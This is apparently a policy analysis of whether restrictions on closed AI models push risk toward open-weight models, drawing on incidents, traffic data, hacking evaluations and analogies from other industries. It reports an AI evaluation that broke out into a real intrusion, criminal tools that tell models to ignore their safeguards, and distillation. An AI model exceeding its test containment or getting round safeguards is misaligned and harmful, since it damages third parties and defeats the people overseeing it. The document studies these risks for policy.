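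The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Its agents took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

This case meets most of the test's criteria. Hugging Face's security team, whose requests looked like an attacker's, switched models straight after the closed ones refused to help. Price and quality don't explain the switch, because the team had tried the closed models first.

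But the restriction was Anthropic's policy, and no law required Fable or Opus to turn away a company investigating a break-in. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued a month earlier, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Government pressure may have made Anthropic more cautious, but Opus also refused to help the company.

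The switch probably also reduced harm, because it helped a victim recover faster. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

Hugging Face did not know at first what kind of model had attacked it, and suggested either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not yet released. OpenAI (2026) says the incident happened during a model evaluation. The investigation used an open-weight model.

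### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 comes closer to an experiment. Anthropic released Fable 5, then widely considered the most capable model available to the public, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using it, including those living in the United States, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone rather than check each customer's nationality, but its older models stayed available.

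The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to instructions for its models that Willison (2026) reproduced. For about 18 days, a government order made a leading closed model unavailable but did not apply to open-weight models.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, gives each company's weekly share of tokens. The table runs from the company that gained the most share between the first and last weeks to the one that lost the most. Fable 5 was available for only the first part of the second week.

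| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

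The figures in *Quantitative Analysis* support a weaker claim than its conclusion that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. Its zeros for Z.ai can't be right, because it also counts about 63 billion tokens a day for Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, in early June, nearly 2% of all traffic. By late June the two GLM models together handled about 330 billion tokens a day, which is roughly 1.9 trillion more a week than in early June.

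Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion. If all the lost tokens had gone to GLM, they would account for about a sixth of its growth. But Anthropic might have grown with the market if Fable 5 had stayed available. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens in the last week than it did. On that generous assumption, the suspension could explain about half of GLM's growth.

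Even that is probably too high, because GLM-5.2 was a good, cheap new model that would have gained users without the suspension. Z.ai launched it one day after the suspension (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*), and it reached Vercel's gateway on 16 June. It cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and reviewers praised it.

Losing Fable 5 does not appear to have sent people straight to Chinese open-weight models. Between the suspension and the release of GLM-5.2, traffic to GLM-5.1 stayed below its usual level, at 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 became available. The rise followed the new release rather than the suspension, although some customers may have needed a few days to choose a replacement.

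The trend towards open-weight models on Vercel's gateway continued through July, even after Fable 5 came back. Fable 5's price may have limited how much people used it after its return. Businesses spent less on it in July than on two of Anthropic's older models, according to billing data that Willison also discusses.

The suspension also left no comparison group of similar customers who kept Fable 5, because Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners. Many Fable 5 users could easily switch to Opus 4.8, which had received far more requests than Fable 5 even while both were available.

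Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) cites experts who said that the suspension, together with the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had fuelled demand for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said developers increasingly saw a risk in relying only on closed American models. Another analyst expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 rather than replace their other models overnight.

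If they are right, the lasting effect may come from what companies expect governments to do. A company that has seen a government switch off a model overnight has a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and a few weeks of traffic data wouldn't show whether it had done so. Current safety laws impose duties much milder than an order to withdraw a model, so they would presumably lead fewer users to switch.

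### Criminals and state groups

These figures are weak evidence about malicious users, who matter most for harm. Developers of closed models publish reports on the ones they catch. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

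Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes some malware that used closed models and some that used open-weight ones. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, used Google's own closed model, Gemini, to rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, through Hugging Face's service. Google attributed PROMPTSTEAL to APT28, a Russian state group, which was using it against Ukraine.

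Tools sold to criminals also use both closed and open-weight models. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two tools sold as WormGPT. One ran on xAI's closed Grok model with instructions to ignore its safeguards, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI built for hacking, relied on commercial products including Gemini. If safeguards had driven criminals away from closed models, a seller would have had little reason to build on one and hide it.

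These reports can't show what proportion of criminals use each kind of model. Anthropic and OpenAI see only their own customers, and an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 on a private server appears in no developer's records. Victims may not be able to identify the model either. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't determine which model was behind them.

The reports do not show displacement either. Showing it would require following the same groups after a developer tightened its safeguards or closed their accounts, to see whether they continued with open-weight models. Some groups in the 2025 reports used several models, but they may not have abandoned any of them. Developers usually close accounts to enforce their own terms, so even a documented switch would be better evidence about the effects of company policy than about the effects of law.

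### Sexual images of real people

The best-documented move towards less regulated models involves image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to produce pictures of particular individuals. Most are small files that users add to an open-weight image generator so it can reproduce one person's face. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many, but not all, were meant for making sexual images.

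Most of these files were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from the companies that handled its card payments. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

The evidence for a move is strong here. The uploads to other sites followed the ban and involved the same files that Civitai had removed, and neither price nor quality explains why anyone would upload them again elsewhere. The number of re-uploads is about a seventh of the Oxford count, though the two counts cover different dates and may define the models differently. It also doesn't measure how many people downloaded the new copies, so it can't be used to calculate a displacement rate. If the copies were harder to find, the ban may have prevented much more harm than it moved to other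 sites.

Law played a smaller part than the payment companies did. Civitai mentioned new legislation when it announced the ban, and President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act days before. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires websites to remove them on request, but it doesn't cover the models that produce them. The payment companies could insist that Civitai remove the models because it needed their services. Their demand didn't bind the people who had made the models, who already had copies.

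## How much danger do the less regulated models add?

Someone who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one can do only as much damage as the open-weight model makes possible. Suppose a closed model would let an intruder cause 10 more units of harm than he could without AI, and the best open-weight model would let him cause 6 more. If a rule stops the closed model from helping him, at most 60% of those 10 units can return through open-weight models. If only half of such intruders switch, the displacement rate is 30%.

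If an intruder has already switched to open-weight models, because closed models refuse his requests or their developers watch for them, a new rule on closed models shifts no risk. For intruders who haven't switched, how much risk the rule can shift depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, a gap researchers usually measure in months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found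 an average lag of three months.

"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older rival if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so on scores alone it was at least five months behind.

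Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen. For example, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 42% and 78%. The private test may simply be harder, but *How far behind are open models*, which compared whole sets of public and private tests, also concluded that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

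The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

A general score is a poor measure of any particular danger, so the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also ran models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months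 earlier on the networks. In 2025 AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

AISI warned against extending the result to other capabilities. It also said the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps, made by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A measurement from October suggests that open-weight models hadn't caught up quickly. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

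| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
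| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag in hacking ability may have grown between July and October, but the organisations used different tests, so the figures don't establish a trend. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the difference in ability can grow if closed models are improving faster.

### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. By then, the model had been available through Moonshot's own service for a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests.

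ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

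The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

How much risk Kimi K3 adds depends on the target, so dividing 17 by 28.5 does not show that it carries 60% of the risk. On this evidence, it adds almost nothing to the risk of the hardest browser attacks. Against a small, badly defended network, one success in ten may be enough, since a criminal can run the attack again or choose another victim. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack such networks by itself if someone gives it a way in, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting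 off alarms.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports separate tests of a copy of Kimi K3 that Irregular ran itself. The model did well on self-contained tasks and was particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

The evaluation company Vals later had models try to break into two simulated networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives overall, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

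In December, AISI reported on tests against a much better defended network with no planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Models look alike on easy tests because they all do well. The gap between them shows on difficult tasks, which are also where a rule on closed models could prevent harm that open-weight models can't yet cause.

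### Does distillation carry the danger across?

Open-weight developers can close some of the gap through distillation, for which they need a stronger model's answers but not its weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on use in certain regions. Anthropic also describes distillation as a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) treats the accusation as part of a long-running dispute over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

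Moonshot denies having made Kimi K3 this way, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true. Anthropic can count requests and trace accounts, but it can't see what another company did with the answers.

Even if the allegations are true, it isn't clear how much the accused companies gained. If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the three companies together would have collected about 32 billion tokens. Developers train advanced models on tens of trillions of tokens, so this would be about a thousandth of one model's training data.

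A small amount of well-chosen data can still matter in the later stages of training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to training after the first stage, including results on tests of exploits that more than doubled. Harvey nearly doubled its score on a legal test with about 1,750 tasks. These examples weaken the argument that 16 million exchanges are too few to matter, though neither shows that the useful data came from a closed model.

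The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. A plausible reason is that closed models block many requests for exploits, which leaves few good answers to copy. If so, general ability would pass to open-weight models faster than dangerous ability.

This matters for displacement because safeguards on closed models might also slow the development of open-weight models. A rule that made closed developers check their customers or block hazardous answers could reduce harm from models it doesn't cover, which would make the displacement rate negative. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. It would fade if open-weight developers learned to produce the data that the safeguards withheld, as Z.ai may have begun to do.

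### What does a new model add?

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a procedure for estimating an open model's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without it. An analyst names a specific threat, assesses how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then looks for evidence of what the open model adds. Finally, the analyst asks how easily the defences could adapt and states the assumptions.

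Criminals attacking a small company's network already have published hacking tools and, since June 2026, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 gets them about six steps further through the 32-step attack and occasionally to the end. That is a real increase in danger, but much smaller than the increase over having no AI at all.

A model's price also affects its marginal risk. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. A model that can do nothing new may still let more people afford attacks, or make more victims worth attacking.

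The added danger is harder to assess in biology. An untrained person who wants to make a pathogen already has textbooks, scientific papers and older models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that the best models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some open-ended questions, and that models were increasingly able to help with laboratory work in real time.

Open-weight models are close behind on at least textbook knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, but CAISI didn't score whether those answers were right. And growing a virus may depend more on equipment and practice than on information.

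No one seems to have published a lag in months for biological risk comparable to AISI's figure for hacking. The same lag would probably help defenders less in biology, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine or a system for screening DNA orders takes far longer.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a test for releasing models. If each developer compares its new model with the best one already available, every release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Five releases that each increase the danger by 10% increase it by 61% in total. California's law avoids part of this problem, because a rival's general-purpose model doesn't count as an existing source.

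### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

As part of a comparison of this kind, OpenAI played the role of a skilled and well-funded attacker and maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025.

For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to making biological threats, rewarding it for good answers. For hacking, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag problems, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI then compared the altered model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its own "High" danger level in both fields.

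The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. It did slightly better than the other open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do. These results contributed to its decision to publish.

The design is good because it measures the model attackers would use. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it could try only the methods it knew in 2025. Later methods may get more capability out of the same weights.

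The comparison is also already dated. In Epoch's table of general ability, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, and o3, the closed model OpenAI used as a reassuring upper reference, scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scores 151.6 without any malicious training. That doesn't prove that Kimi K2.6 passes OpenAI's "High" level, since general ability and danger differ, but a developer releasing a model today would have to repeat the study rather than rely on the 2025 result.

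### What developers test before release

Few open-weight developers have published anything like it. According to CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results for hacking, resistance to hijacking, or its safeguards. The company did claim that the model's programming ability was between that of two recent Claude models. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 likewise compares the model's scores with those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

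Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai published the model's hacking scores, let vetted security companies examine it, and then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

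The leading closed developers have gone further in at least some respects. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their outer safeguards, which it could hardly have done without Anthropic's and OpenAI's cooperation. Both companies also make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploits. Z.ai planned a similar "trusted access" programme for the most sensitive functions of GLM-5.3, but it couldn't supervise how people used weights that anyone could download.

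Open weights make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published a detailed report 22 days after the release, without needing Z.ai's permission. But by then nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. The joint test of Kimi K3 could take place before the weights were public only because Moonshot had sold access to the model first.

These government tests understate what an attacker could get from open weights. CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place, and AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance. The refusals hardly mattered for GLM-5.2, which refused no requests in CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks.

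### What are a few months worth?

If open-weight models catch up within months, a rule on closed models might only postpone the danger. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that the debate over restricting Claude Mythos Preview no longer mattered because of progress in freely available models. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

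AISI instead treats the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

A little arithmetic shows why people can look at the same lag and disagree. Suppose a rule keeps a dangerous ability from attackers until open-weight models acquire it L months later, and that attackers then do as much harm per month as they would have done with the closed model. Leaving aside what weaker models can do in the meantime, the displacement rate over a period of T months is:

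1 − L/T

With a lag of seven months, the rate is about 42% over one year and 81% over three. With a lag of four months, the figures are about 67% and 89%. The rule therefore looks useful over the next year, but most of the harm returns over a longer period.

The formula assumes that defenders do nothing during the lag. If they used that time to prevent half of the later harm, the one-year rate with a seven-month lag would fall from 42% to 21%. Closed developers also keep producing new abilities, and as long as the lag lasts, each one will reach less regulated models only after its own delay.

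Mythos Preview provides some evidence of what defenders can do. From April 2026 Anthropic offered it to large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through Project Glasswing. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper that compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use the model. The 13 each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month, on a base of 29. Their own security teams went from finding about 4 a month to 32.

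Those figures probably overstate the benefit, because Anthropic chose the participants and large American companies differ from Chinese ones in many ways. When the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China, the increase shrank to about 40%. On the same base, that is roughly 12 extra flaws a month, which is still a lot to find before criminals do.

A fix for a security flaw protects users only once they install it, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 took public fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

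Time to prepare is most useful to organisations that can update their systems quickly. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replied that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

On balance, the delay looks valuable for defending against hacking, though more so for banks and software companies than for hospitals. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so the delay was going to be short. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. A law would add such a delay only if the developer wouldn't have imposed it anyway.

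### The worst incidents involved closed models

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models were behind the most serious known incidents. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, traces the rise of automated hacking through two of these incidents, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face.

This is a good reason to keep strict rules on closed developers, who have the most capable models. It is weaker evidence that open weights are safe, because if a similar espionage campaign had run on downloaded weights, no developer would have seen it.

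The two incidents also suggest different amounts of displacement. The break-in at Hugging Face began as an evaluation inside OpenAI, and no criminal had ordered it. If a rule had made OpenAI contain its tests better, nobody would have turned to an open-weight model to do the same damage. Rules against accidents like this should displace very little risk.

Spies do look for substitutes. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but a similar group could now probably do much of the same work with a model whose developer cannot cut off access. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 after it had disclosed the group's campaign.

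## What happened when other industries were regulated unevenly?

Nobody has measured displacement in AI, but economists have measured something similar in other industries. Rules on mortgage lending, carbon emissions, pornography sites and the mixing of drugs by pharmacies have all applied to some companies and not others. Most of the studies count loans, tonnes or hours, so they show how much activity moved but only sometimes how much harm moved with it.

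### Mortgages after the financial crisis

Regulators limit the risks American banks can take with deposits. A "shadow bank" lends without taking deposits, so many of those limits don't apply to it. After the 2008 crisis, regulators tightened the rules on banks, and shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

The internet was also changing how people borrowed in those years. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of regulation from that of technology by comparing local markets. It examines four burdens on banks: higher capital requirements, new treatment of the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. Each burden fell more heavily on some banks, and so on some local markets, than on others. In all four comparisons, banks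 cut back more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

The researchers then built a model of the whole market and used it to attribute roughly 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. The 60% differs from a displacement rate, which would compare the shadow banks' extra lending with the lending that banks gave up. Since shadow banks only partly filled the gap, that rate was presumably below 100%, at least when measured in loans.

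The estimate is also less certain than it looks. According to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, a 2017 draft attributed up to 55% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 35% to technology. In slides from an early version, Buchak and colleagues linked average exposure to the lawsuits with a 6.5-point rise in shadow banks' local share. When they accounted for how much of each county's lending came from big banks, the effect fell to about 2.3 points.

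Sarto and Wang (2023) offer falling interest rates as another explanation for the growth of shadow banks. Cheap deposits give banks less of an advantage when rates are low. A nationwide fall in rates can't easily explain why shadow banks grew most where regulators pressed banks hardest, but it could account for some of the growth attributed to regulation in the model.

It is harder to say how much risk moved. According to the slides, shadow banks' loans were only 0.02% to 0.04% more likely to default. But in the 2017 draft, Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks made three-quarters of the loans to the most indebted borrowers. The default figures also cover only a few years without a housing crash, which are a poor test of such loans.

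Shadow banks grew mainly in the part of the mortgage market where lenders can easily sell their loans. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary "conforming" mortgages with "jumbo" ones. Government-backed companies buy conforming mortgages, so a lender can make one, sell it and lend the money again. Jumbo mortgages exceed the size limit for those purchases, so a lender usually has to keep them for years. Shadow banks' share of conforming loans rose from around 25% in 2008 to almost 60% in 2017, according to Stanford's *Regulation of the Mortgage Market Must Consider Shadow Banks*. Banks kept about 80% of the jumbo market.

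The banks' share jumps by 30 percentage points exactly at the size limit, which suggests that shadow banks lacked the money to hold loans they couldn't sell. If banks had a larger share of jumbo loans because richer people prefer banks, their share should rise gradually with the size of the loan.

When banks ran short of capital, they also made more loans to sell and fewer to keep, as shadow banks do.

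Researchers have found similar shifts in other kinds of lending. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) describes an accounting change that led banks to tighten their personal lending. Applications to an online lender rose by 25% in areas where more of the local banks were affected.

### Carbon leakage in models and in trade data

The carbon leakage rates of 5% to 130% that the IPCC surveyed in 2007 came from models, and later models mostly give rates near the bottom of that range. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* The rates typically ran from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%.

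Economists model uneven carbon pricing by raising the price of carbon in one group of countries and calculating what happens in the rest. Emissions can move to the other countries in two ways. Steelmakers that pay for carbon lose customers to steelmakers that don't. And when the regulated countries burn less fuel, the world price of fuel falls, so other countries burn more of it.

Trade data show much less leakage. The EU has made power stations and heavy industry pay for their emissions since 2005. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that trade shifted more in industries that faced higher carbon costs.

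The two results don't necessarily conflict. European factories received many of their emission permits free, and the permits were cheap for much of the period, so companies had little reason to move. Trade figures also leave out the emissions that rise elsewhere when fuel gets cheaper, since a country can burn more oil without exporting anything to Europe. The trade study is good evidence that a mild rule drove few factories away, but it can't show what a strict one would do.

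Since January 2026, EU importers of steel, cement and several other goods have owed a border carbon charge for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. In Branger and Quirion's collection, the average leakage rate with a border charge was 6%. Such a charge removes foreign producers' cost advantage in the European market, but it doesn't help a European steelmaker that competes in Brazil, and it has little effect on leakage through fuel prices.

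### Age checks on pornography sites

The closest case to AI is probably the American state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and 25 states had such laws by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The laws bind foreign sites too, but states have had trouble enforcing them abroad. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of these states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and kept operating.

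*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to tracking. Because states acted at different times, the researchers could compare devices in a state that had just lost access to Pornhub with devices in states that still had it. They followed each group from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after. The records include visits made through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, so people who evaded the block this way stayed in the data.

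For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites before the block:

- 50 were already on sites that never complied;
- 30 continued on the sites that complied, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 moved from sites that complied to sites that didn't;
- 10 disappeared.

These figures give something close to a displacement rate, measured in hours of viewing rather than harm. Viewing on the compliant sites fell by 20 hours and viewing elsewhere rose by 10, so the rate is 50%. But a teenager who reaches Pornhub through a VPN doesn't meet an age check either. If the 30 VPN hours also count as escaping the rule, then 40 of the 50 hours that left the regulated sites continued without a check, and the rate is 80%. Total viewing falls by 10 hours on either count. Another 50 hours were on non-compliant sites all along, so they reflect a gap in the law's enforcement.

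Search data alone can't show how many people switched to non-compliant sites. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that passed the laws with a weighted mix of states that didn't. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main compliant site had dropped by 51%, while those for a major non-compliant site had risen by 48.1% and those for VPNs by 23.6%. The first two figures don't mean that nearly everyone switched, because each is a percentage of a different starting amount and a search isn't a visit.

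The browsing study doesn't cover private browsing, and it infers VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites. It tracked only adults, although the laws exist to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 gave up less viewing than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might give up less as well. But viewing fell more on family computers in homes with children than on those in homes without, which suggests the opposite.

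States can still pursue the sites that ignored their laws. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law in June 2025. That August, the Florida Attorney General sued the companies behind XVideos and XNXX. He had written to two of the companies in April, but the sites had made no changes.

### Pharmacies that became manufacturers

An American pharmacy can mix, or "compound", a drug for a patient who needs something no manufacturer sells, such as a version without an ingredient the patient is allergic to. Federal law exempts this work from the approval and factory standards that bind drug companies. The exemption suits a pharmacist filling one prescription, but some pharmacies used it to make drugs in bulk. One of them, the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts, shipped contaminated steroid injections across the country in 2012. More than 750 people fell ill with fungal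 meningitis and other infections, and more than 60 died.

No study appears to have estimated how much of this business the rules on manufacturers created. The exemption was decades old, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison. Hospitals also bought compounded drugs because the manufacturers' versions were scarce, which would have happened to some extent under any rules. Part of the danger is therefore better described as a gap in the rules than as risk that the rules shifted.

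The case does show why it isn't enough to measure how much activity moves to unregulated suppliers. A shadow bank's mortgage was about as likely to be repaid as a bank's, but a vial from an unsterile room could kill the patient. A rule that moves a few customers to a far more dangerous supplier can do more harm than one that moves half the market to a supplier nearly as safe as the regulated ones.

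Congress responded in 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which created a category between pharmacy and manufacturer called an "outsourcing facility". These facilities can make drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions if they register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), follow factory quality standards and accept inspections. They don't have to put each drug through the full approval process. Registration is voluntary, but a pharmacy that doesn't register can't lawfully make drugs in bulk for hospitals under the older exemption.

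### Following a product through later hands

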